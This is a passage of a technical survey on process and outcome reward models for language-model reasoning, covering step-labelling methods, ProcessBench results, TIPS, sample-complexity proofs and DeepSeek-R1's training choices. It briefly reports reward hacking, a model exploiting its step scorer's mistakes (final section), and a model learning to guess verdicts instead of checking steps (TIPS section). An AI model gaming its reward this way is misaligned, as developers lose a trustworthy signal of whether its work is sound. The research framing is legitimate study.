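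The process reward model was trained on 14,932 examples and the outcome reward model on a similar number, 11,654. Each outcome example compared two whole attempts, while each process example compared two versions of a single step. GPT-4o had to go through every attempt step by step to produce either kind of example, so the process reward model's advantage didn't come from a larger labelling effort.

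The advantage depended on how the step scores were combined. The 60.3% comes from giving each attempt the score of its highest-scoring step. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gave only 23.1%, far below the outcome reward model. Nath and colleagues explain that multiplication favours short attempts, while averaging or taking the lowest score penalises an attempt that makes a mistake and later recovers. The highest-scoring step also tends to come late, when it is easier to see whether the attempt has succeeded, so using its score is closer to judging the outcome. Nath and colleagues compared these options on the test questions, which probably makes the best one look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

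More detailed labels made the results worse. Each step consists of a thought, a choice of tool, the input to that tool and the result it returns. The process reward model scored 60.3% when each step had a single label and 49.5% when each of the four parts had its own. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finer labels were noisier and left the model less freedom to learn what makes a step good.

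## Step labels produced without people

People probably spent thousands of hours producing the step labels in PRM800K. Several methods now replace that work with computation, either when producing the labels or each time the trained reward model checks a solution. Most of these methods still need an answer key, which is easy to get for mathematics problems.

### Continuing a solution from each step

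Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by testing whether a language model can still reach the right answer from it. The model receives the problem and the solution up to that step, and writes N different continuations. A program then compares their final answers with the answer key. This is called Monte Carlo estimation, and it gives two kinds of label:

hard label: 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

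soft label: the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer

Labelling a 10-step solution takes 80 rollouts, at eight per step. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. If these had six steps on average, the labels took about 21 million rollouts from a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers call this computation a limitation but say it still costs much less than human labelling.

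When each was trained on 10,000 examples, the process reward model was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the outcome reward model. This comparison doesn't count the rollouts used to produce the step labels. Labelling the steps of a six-step solution takes 48 extra rollouts, and the program grades all of them against the same answer key. An outcome reward model trained on 49 times as many solutions might have been as accurate.

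Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of rollouts with a method called OmegaPRM. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a first mistake, which a binary search can find. Suppose the mistake is in step 7 of 10. Some continuations from step 5 succeed, so the mistake comes later. None from step 7 succeed, so it is in step 6 or 7. Some from step 6 succeed, which leaves step 7. These three tests take eight rollouts each, or 24 in total. Some positions need a fourth test, so the maximum is 32, compared with 80 for testing every step. For M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts falls from kM to about k log₂ M.

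With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels with OmegaPRM, compared with 200,000 by testing every step. They split solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search reduces the number of tests per solution by a factor of four. They also store the rollouts and search the failed ones for mistakes, instead of starting each search with a new solution. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) reduces the number of rollouts differently, by starting with 6 continuations per step and allowing up to 32.

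### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

A model may write 7 × 8 = 54, notice the mistake two lines later and still finish with the right answer. The wrong step then gets a label of 1 because the continuation succeeded. A correct first step in a very hard problem may get a label of 0 because the model can't finish the solution.

Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. Suppose that 10% of continuations succeed both from a certain wrong step and from a certain correct one. One success is enough for a hard label of 1, so with eight continuations each step has a 57% chance of getting that label. With 32, the chance is 97%. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand and found that 86% of the hard labels were right with four continuations per step, but that accuracy fell with more.

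Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a solution is to succeed from the current step, whereas a process reward model should judge whether that step is correct. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and tested this claim with a benchmark from the same team.

The benchmark is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,400 solutions by 12 language models, to problems that range from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH). A model has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. If it finds the first mistake in a fraction a of the flawed solutions and accepts a fraction b of the sound ones, its score is

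F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A model that accepts every solution scores zero. The scores below are averages over the four sets of problems. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the mistakes and could consult the correct solutions. At least three experts had to agree on each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five experts agreed.

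Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. The last column gives the share of correct answers when the reward model picked one of eight solutions, averaged over seven other tests.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
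| Monte Carlo, the Qwen team's own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best score on ProcessBench with the fewest samples. Monte Carlo labels did better than human labels on GSM8K, 74.0 against 68.2, but much worse on Omni-MATH, 19.8 against 44.3. This fits the explanation above, because a right answer is less reliable evidence of good reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

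The reward models rank differently in the last column, where all four did worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%. Choosing the best of eight measures only final answers, so a reward model isn't penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that several published process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were largely judging the answer. Luo and colleagues found that OmegaPRM's labels worked better than PRM800K's, but they also measured this mainly by final answers.

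### Labels from a stronger model

The labels in the table's third row came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged every step of the 860,000 solutions. Such labels are called distilled, because a smaller model learns from a larger one's judgments. Judging a solution usually takes less computation than generating dozens of continuations, but the smaller model also learns the judge's mistakes. The judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for the model trained on its labels.

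Combining the judge with Monte Carlo labels removes some of the labeling errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first mistake in the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter model they released, which was trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5.

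Distillation requires a judge that is better at finding mistakes than the model being trained, so it is of little use to the developer of the strongest model. *ScalePRM* (2025) instead uses more computation to check each solution, without an answer key.

Reward models that write out their reasoning can also learn from a small number of human labels. The models in the table read a solution and output a number for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) contrasts these with generative reward models, which write a critique and then judge the step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, ThinkPRM, which learned from as few as 8,000 step labels, about 1% of the number in PRM800K. A larger model wrote the example critiques, and the labels were used to filter them.

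In a later comparison, a 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 scored by the 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K. Because the models differ in size, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the critiques. ThinkPRM also moves some of the work from training to use, since it has to write a critique of every solution it checks.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

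The method that takes the least work is to copy the verdict on the final answer to every step, as Uesato and colleagues did for their outcome reward model. If a solution has a wrong answer and its first mistake is in step 7 of 10, this method marks six correct steps as wrong. *FreePRM* (2025) trains on labels copied this way but adds a third option for steps whose correctness is unclear. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a model trained on pseudo-labels, and finds that real step labels still matter a lot on that benchmark.

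Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from the way a reward model computes its verdict. They use two copies of a language model, one in training (π) and one that stays fixed (π_ref). The score of a solution y is

β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens, and each step has its own share of the sum. If the trained copy gives a step twice the probability that the fixed copy does, the step adds 0.69β.

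These step scores are called implicit process rewards, and they need no labels beyond the answer key. When Yuan and colleagues added the step labels from *Math-Shepherd*, their model didn't improve further. But training checks only the total score for the whole solution, and a model can get that total right while crediting the wrong steps. On ProcessBench, a model trained this way on 197,000 solutions scored only 41.5. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue that learning implicit rewards during reinforcement learning works only under strict assumptions. Their alternative learns step rewards from experts' worked solutions, without step labels.

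### TIPS: rewarding only the verdict

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) combine written checks with outcome labels. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its checks, and gives a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer. The step labels don't affect the reward, which is 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

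One solution in the paper gives 0 raised to the power 5^6431564 as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A small Qwen model worked through the solution, found that it confused the base with the exponent, and marked the step and the final answer as wrong. A model that missed the confusion would probably have accepted the answer and received no reward.

During training, the model judges the same solution several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If five of eight attempts give the right verdict, the average reward is 0.625. Those five attempts get a score of +0.375 and the other three get −0.625. The algorithm applies each score to every token in the attempt, including the checks and the step labels. Careful checking therefore becomes more likely to the extent that it leads to right verdicts.

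Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set, so the labels contain at most 3,200 bits. They compared several ways to train the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| None, only asked to check each step | 63.8 |
| Monte Carlo step labels | 61.7 |
| Implicit process rewards, 3,200 solutions | 26.7 |
| Implicit process rewards, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
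| Reinforcement learning on solving problems | 62.8 |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |

TIPS was the only method in the table that did better than just asking the model to check for mistakes. The improvement didn't come from getting better at mathematics overall. The model trained to solve problems scored higher than the TIPS model on two recent competitions, but it was no better at finding mistakes than before training.

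The "thinking" version of the model, which writes longer reasoning, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored every other trained reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when asked to check the solutions.

Two PhD-level annotators checked the results for 60 ProcessBench solutions. The TIPS version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct correctly located the first mistake in 47 of them, and also explained it correctly in 38 of those 47.

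This method needs fewer labels but more computation. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote about 1,800 tokens each time it judged a solution. It judges each solution several times during training, and it has to write out its judgments again whenever someone uses it as a reward model.

### How much a right verdict reveals about the steps

Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much information the written checks contain about the steps. Let Z be the written checks, Y the correct step labels and D the correct verdict. R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how many bits one quantity provides about another.

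If the model's verdict is wrong with probability P, the checks must contain information about the right verdict:

I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P).

Here H(P) is the same function as for the information in a right-or-wrong label. The checks could provide this information without providing any about the steps, but only to the extent that the steps leave the verdict open:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R).

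Together these give

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R).

Suppose that half the solutions are right and that R doesn't help predict which, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the checks contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

This guarantee is weak because the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while the position of the first mistake in a 10-step solution can carry up to 3.5 bits. When the steps fully determine the verdict, checks containing only the words "the answer is wrong" could satisfy the bound, since they show that some step is wrong but not which one. The evidence that TIPS teaches a model to locate mistakes therefore comes from the experiments.

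The bound also becomes very loose on hard problems, where bad reasoning often leads to right answers. Based on the counts in ProcessBench, knowing whether a solution contains any mistake leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the final answer on GSM8K, but 0.7 bits on Omni-MATH. (Knowing where the mistakes are might reduce this somewhat.) Yet the thinking model improved from 59.4 to 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so checking steps must help with the verdict in ways this calculation doesn't capture.

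### When TIPS should fail

The bound is more useful for predicting where the method will have trouble. If the model can guess the verdict without working through the solution, H(D | R) is small and careful checking brings little extra reward. The bound is also weak if training doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, or if the steps carry little information about the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that the model must already be able to write useful checks, a condition that isn't in the formula.

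An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seems to have learned to guess. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A counterpart trained on reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept improving on both measures. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses get shorter, both of which a developer can observe without step labels.

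In another test, TIPS trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to output the labels immediately, without written checks. The model's ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with checks, and its verdicts became less accurate. Without checks, its attempts to label the same solution were almost identical, so they usually received the same reward and the algorithm had no difference in reward to learn from.

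### What the score of 85.2 can be compared with

The 85.2 is nearly 29 points above the score for the model trained on PRM800K, but the models started from very different levels:

| Starting model | Trained with | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | PRM800K | 19.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TIPS | 60.3 | 85.2 |

Before TIPS, the newer model already scored higher than the older one did after training on human labels. The human labels brought a larger improvement than TIPS, 36.6 points compared with 24.9, but points are probably harder to gain from a higher starting score. The first row also mixes two ways of checking, because the untrained model wrote critiques and the trained one output scores.

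Fan and colleagues' experiments show that 3,200 outcome labels can greatly improve a model that can already reason. They don't show whether so few labels could replace 800,000 step labels for a model that can't. Fan and colleagues also didn't train Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, so their results don't compare the two kinds of label on the same model. The 3,200 figure excludes all the data used to teach Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write long chains of reasoning.

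Some of the improvement may have come from learning the test's requirements. Before training, the thinking model scored only 52.1 on the grade-school problems, lower than on the olympiad ones. It could solve 80% of the problems in a difficult competition, so it could probably follow the grade-school arithmetic. It may have been too strict about minor flaws or had trouble with the output format, and training on a few thousand verdicts could correct either problem.

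### Agents and actions that can't be undone

TIPS helped much less with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Fan and colleagues trained three models on 2,905 records of agents at work, such as web searches and customer-service conversations. After training, the models located the first mistake in 45% to 49% of records on average, an increase of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. One model got worse on one of the four task sets.

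An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if every step it took was reasonable, and it can succeed despite taking a useless step. The outcome of a task is therefore weaker evidence about the individual steps than it is in mathematics, as the last term of the bound would predict.

Monte Carlo labels may be impossible to produce for an agent's steps. To continue from step 5 eight times, a developer has to return to the situation after step 5, which may not be possible once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring steps that the agent has already taken. It uses the same log ratio as implicit process rewards, but compares a published model that has been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of it, so it needs no labels or further training.

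Oh and colleagues had the Qwen3.5-9B model attempt each task eight times, then used these scores to choose one attempt. Across four sets of agent tasks, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for attempts chosen at random and 54.9% for those chosen using ThinkPRM. They picked the best way of combining the token scores for each task, which favours their method. However, they report that a single fixed way also beat the alternatives.

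The method works best with the exact model version from which reinforcement learning started, which companies rarely publish. Oh and colleagues measured the difference by training a model themselves on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When they used the exact starting version, choosing attempts by score found a successful one for all 64 test puzzles. When they used the publicly available base model instead, choosing by score was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random.

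## Proofs about rewarding each step or only the total

Monte Carlo labels and implicit process rewards both derive step scores from final answers. Jia and colleagues proved that doing this adds little to the number of examples a learner needs if its data cover the task well enough, a condition that matters a great deal for long solutions.

### From totals to step rewards

In the formal setup, a task takes H steps. At each step the learner is in some state, chooses an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the learner wants the policy with the highest average total reward. When a language model solves a problem, the state is the problem and the text so far, the action is the next step, and the model is the policy.

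The learner receives n recorded attempts by an existing policy, called the data policy here. Each record includes the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total reward, R, under outcome supervision. Jia and colleagues assume that R lies between 0 and 1.

To turn totals into step rewards, they split the attempts into two halves. On the first half, they choose from a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions the one that minimises

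Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²,

summed over attempts, where s and a are the states and actions. They then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and any algorithm designed for step rewards can learn from the result. In the same way, someone could estimate the price of each dish from restaurant bills that show only totals, provided that customers order different combinations.

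A dish that nobody orders would remain a mystery, and the same is true of actions that the data policy never takes. The coverage coefficient C measures this problem for a policy π. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

P[π reaches state s and takes action a] / P[the data policy does].

For any policy π, the estimated average total then differs from the true one by at most

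H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

with confidence 1 − δ, up to a constant factor. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of H³ C log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² attempts. To pick the best policy this way, the learner needs good coverage of every policy it considers. A more cautious version, which judges each policy by the worst model of the task that still fits the data, needs good coverage of only the best policy.

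### Why errors in the early and late steps can't hide each other

An older argument compares the probabilities of whole attempts. Suppose the data policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of ten steps, and the state is just the step number. A policy that always takes the first action produces a single sequence, which the data policy produces once in 1,024 attempts on average. But the data policy takes each action in that sequence half the time, so C is only 2.

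The new bound has a factor of H³, so it isn't better for very short tasks. In this example, with constants ignored, 2^H first exceeds 2H³ at 12 steps. At 30 steps, 2H³ is 54,000 and 2^H is about a billion.

To use C, Jia and colleagues had to rule out reward errors that cancel out within a recorded attempt. Least squares makes the totals right on those attempts, but the estimated rewards could still be too high early in an attempt and too low later. A new policy might then combine early and late steps that are both overestimated.

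Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the estimated rewards sum to 0.3 too much along one and 0.3 too little along the other. What happens after that state doesn't depend on the route to it, so the data contain both routes with the same continuations. An error in a continuation's estimated rewards could cancel one route's error but not both. Some estimated totals would be wrong, so a least-squares fit would tend to rule out this reward function.

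More generally, among attempts that pass through a given state, the variance of the total error is the variance of the error before the state plus the variance of the error after it. If the total error is small, both parts must be nearly constant, except at states that the data policy rarely visits. The new policy visits those states at most C times as often as the data policy does. At all other states, the errors before and after cancel, whichever route the new policy takes. The full proof shows that switching to the new policy raises the mean squared error of the totals by at most a factor of about H³C.

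### The price of using totals

Polynomial factors can still add greatly to the data required. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so the total can be as high as H. On that scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues grows as H⁵/ε². Ren and Xie reduced this to H⁴/ε² and proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

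With step rewards, the worst case takes at least on the order of H³/ε² attempts. Step rewards therefore reduce the number of attempts by at most a factor of about H, or ten for a ten-step task. But each attempt then has H labels instead of one, so step rewards don't reduce the total number of labels in these worst cases.

Both papers extend their results to data that record only which of two attempts a person preferred. With such data, the bound from Jia and colleagues gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the total reward. They attribute this factor to the standard model of how people choose.

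### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards estimated from rollouts. Let μ be any policy. V(s) is the average reward that μ earns from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the average if the learner first takes action a and then follows μ. The soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* are estimates of Q, since they give the chance of reaching the right answer after a certain step. The advantage,

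A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

is how much better the action is than what μ would usually do.

They proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward. If each action leads to a definite next state, the advantage equals the reward plus the change in V. Adding up the advantages over an attempt cancels every intermediate V and leaves the total reward minus V at the start. Every attempt has the same start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. With random transitions, the same holds on average. Estimated advantages with a root-mean-square error of η lower the learner's average reward by at most 2H√C × η, where C now has to cover every policy.

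Q-values don't have this property. In the paper's counterexample, the first action leads to state b or c and gives no reward. The second action gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at b, and either 2/3 or 1/2 at c. The policy μ goes to b, but would choose the worse action in either state.

| Route | Actual reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
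| b, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to c and loses a third of the possible reward. This happens because the sum counts the expected future reward from c twice, once when the learner arrives there and again when it acts.

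This is a problem for reinforcement learning that adds up step scores, but not necessarily for choosing among finished solutions. The remedy is to reward each step by the change in soft label from the previous step. If the soft labels for three successive steps are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the second and third steps should receive rewards of +0.2 and −0.5.

### Ten steps, each right with probability 0.4

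Suppose a model has to get ten steps right in a row, and each step is right with probability 0.4 if all the earlier ones were. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 9,500 attempts. If a checker accepts every right step, rejects every wrong one and lets the model try again from the same point, each step takes 2.5 tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 25 single-step tries.

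The checker and the retries contribute very different amounts:

| Method | Steps written per right solution |
|---|---|
| Check only the final answer | 95,000 |
| Check every step, start again after a mistake | 16,000 |
| Check every step, retry from the last right step | 25 |

The checker alone saves a factor of six, because the model can abandon an attempt at its first mistake. Keeping the correct steps before that mistake saves another factor of more than 600. Retrying without a checker doesn't solve the problem, because the model can't tell which steps to keep. Monte Carlo labels would hardly help either. Even after a correct first step, only one continuation in 3,800 succeeds, so eight continuations would almost certainly all fail.

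The theorem from Jia and colleagues still applies here, but its coverage coefficient, C, is again about 9,500. For a language model, the state includes all the text so far. A policy that always writes the right steps reaches the correct final step with probability 1, while the data policy does so with probability 0.4¹⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state contains the whole text, their coefficient essentially becomes the one for complete attempts.

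In the worst case, learning from step labels on a fixed data set also takes at least on the order of C/ε² attempts. A set of 1,000 recorded attempts would include about ten whose first five steps are right, but would have only a 10% chance of including a complete solution. The labels would identify the attempts that started correctly, but they wouldn't supply the missing steps.

Coverage would be much better if the ten steps were separate exam questions and the total were the number of right answers. The state would then be only the question number, and C would be 2.5. But if the examiner reported only whether all ten answers were right, the outcome would be a product of the step rewards instead of a sum, and the theorem would not apply.

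Ren and Xie proved that this kind of outcome can make learning exponentially hard even when C is at most 2. To get within 1/8 of the best success probability, any learner with fixed data may need more than 2^(H−2) attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and about 270 million for thirty. Similarly, a random setting of a lock with H two-way switches almost never opens it, and you learn almost nothing about any single switch from a failure. If each switch were labeled right or wrong, you could work out the whole combination from one attempt.

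So the advantage of step labels depends on what the learner is missing. In the lock example, the data already contains every switch position and lacks only the labels. The learner in the ten-step example is also missing the correct later steps and has to generate them.

### When the starting model almost never succeeds

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model. Their model chooses each of N tokens from k possibilities using a linear rule. Each prompt has exactly one right response, and the margin γ measures how clearly the best rule separates the right next token from the others.

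If the pretrained model produces the right response with probability at least α, outcome rewards can reduce the error to ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² checks of complete responses. This number is practical when α is 10%. When the model does no better than guessing, α is k^(−N), so the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the response.

For step rewards, they use a procedure like the one in the ten-step example. If the model's complete response is wrong, it builds a new one token by token, and samples each token until the checker accepts one or a limit is reached. In the worst case, this changes the number of checks as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

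outcome rewards: (k^N + 1/ε) / γ²

step rewards with retries: (Nk + 1/ε) / γ²

The ten-step example has the same form, with 2.5 in place of k. 2.5¹⁰ is about 9,500, and 10 × 2.5 is 25.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved that no other method using outcome rewards and the same pretrained model can avoid the exponential term in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't easily avoid it either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, any pretraining method can leave a model that does no better than guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. With somewhat more examples, supervised training already reaches an error of about ε without reinforcement learning.

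They describe this barrier as computational, whereas Jia and colleagues studied a statistical question. Even a perfect reward model learned from totals would have nothing to reward until the language model found a right response. Their measurements of Qwen3-8B are consistent with this. Post-training raised the probability of right answers on many problems from the MATH test, but on the hardest ones the estimated probability was zero both before and after.

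The assumption of a perfect checker matters less than it seems to. If the checker in the ten-step example accepts 5% of wrong steps, about half of the finished solutions contain a mistake. If the model also checks the final answer and starts again when it is wrong, a right solution takes about 48 step attempts, compared with 25 with a perfect checker, assuming that a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. The assumption of a single right response is harder to assess because most mathematics problems have many valid solutions.

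*Verify to Amplify* (2026) also studies learned verifiers that check a model's reasoning step by step, and uses them to improve weak generators. It proves that interaction is necessary in general, because learning only by imitating recorded solutions can require more examples. The theorems on imitating full chains avoid the search problem in another way, because the chains already contain the right steps.

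### Learners that collect their own data

A learner that explores can improve its coverage by choosing what to try next. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from totals in about

C_cov d H³ / ε²

attempts. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and C_cov is the coverage coefficient that the best possible data set would have. The total reward is again at most 1. This is only about H times as many attempts as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

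The proof assumes that the candidates include the true reward and value functions, and that a second set of functions can represent every one-step update the algorithm makes. The algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, although Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for tasks without random transitions.

A learner that explores can't safely estimate the step rewards first and then choose a policy, as the method for fixed data does. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. An incorrect estimate might give 0 for the first step, and 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2 in the second. Under both the true rewards and this estimate, action 2 has a total of 0.39. A learner that starts with the incorrect estimate will keep choosing action 2, see the total it predicted, and never discover that action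 1 earns 0.40. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward function and the value function together, favoring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

They also found a two-step task in which totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. The learner picks a direction a in d-dimensional space and tries to match a hidden direction v. Let x measure how well the two agree, with x = 1 for a perfect match. The rewards are

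step 1: (1 + x + max(0, x − b)) / 3

step 2: (1 − x) / 3

where b is a threshold. The second reward changes steadily with x, so it shows whether a new guess is closer than the last. When the learner sees only the total, the two x terms cancel. The total is 2/3 for every guess except one very close to v.

With step rewards, the task requires on the order of d²/ε² attempts, or 4 million for d = 200 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With totals, the learner has to search through about 4 × 10¹⁷ well-separated directions. Step rewards avoid that search by letting the learner infer the value of directions it hasn't tried. C_cov is also exponentially large in this task, so the result is consistent with the positive one.

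The example is artificial, and few real tasks would have step rewards that cancel out so exactly. But it shows that even a short task can need step rewards, so the difficulty doesn't always come from the number of steps.

### A claimed gap for verifiers

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that training a verifier to judge whether a chain of n steps reaches the right answer takes about n/ln n times as many examples with answer labels as with step labels. For 20 steps, that is about 6.7 times as many. The result requires that two models in the class can have the same distribution of answers but different distributions of intermediate steps, which is probably true of most language models.

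The bounds printed in the theorem don't support this ratio. For T examples and a measure d of the richness of the class, they are

step labels: error ≤ d n ln(T/n) / T

answers only: error ≥ d n ln T / T.

Both bounds contain the factor n, so they differ only by a factor of ln T / ln(T/n), which is about 1.5 for n = 20 steps and T = 10,000 examples. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are vacuous at practical sizes, because d is around a billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

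The thesis reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the formula n/ln n predicts 5.4 for chains of average length. Many formulas could come that close to a single measurement, so this one is better treated as a conjecture than an established rate. If it held, step labels would cut the number of examples needed for 20-step chains by a factor of 6.7, but each example would need 20 labels, so the total number of labels would triple.

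## Training reasoning models on final answers or on steps

Whether step labels are worth collecting also depends on the size of the training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a very large run that taught a language model to reason by rewarding final answers that a program could check. It also explains why the company gave up on scoring the steps.

### Learning from 5.3 million attempts

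The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It wrote 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a right answer, plus an equally weighted one for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward r_i gets the score

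A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 attempts are right and the format is always correct, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87.

As in TIPS, every token in an attempt shares this score, so a correct line in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one update.

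An older algorithm, PPO, is designed to give each token its own score. It trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. This is hard when the model often revises what it has written, because an attempt that starts badly may still end well. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting, which relies partly on the predictions for intermediate points. It came close to GRPO only at a setting where the final reward determines the score and the prediction is subtracted only as a baseline.

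DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. It lists about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. However, it also says the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which would mean about 208,000 questions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, or about four cents per attempt.

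Some outcome labels took work to prepare. For programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and known incorrect ones to select tests that catch mistakes. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

### Why DeepSeek rejected step scores

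People couldn't have labelled the steps of 5.3 million attempts, because that would take about 400,000 hours at 4.6 minutes per attempt, the time in OpenAI's example. A learned process reward model would have to score the steps instead. DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using one.

DeepSeek describes three problems with scoring steps. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, steps are hard to judge, because labels from models may not be good enough and labels from people don't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to correct those mistakes takes more computation and complicates the process.

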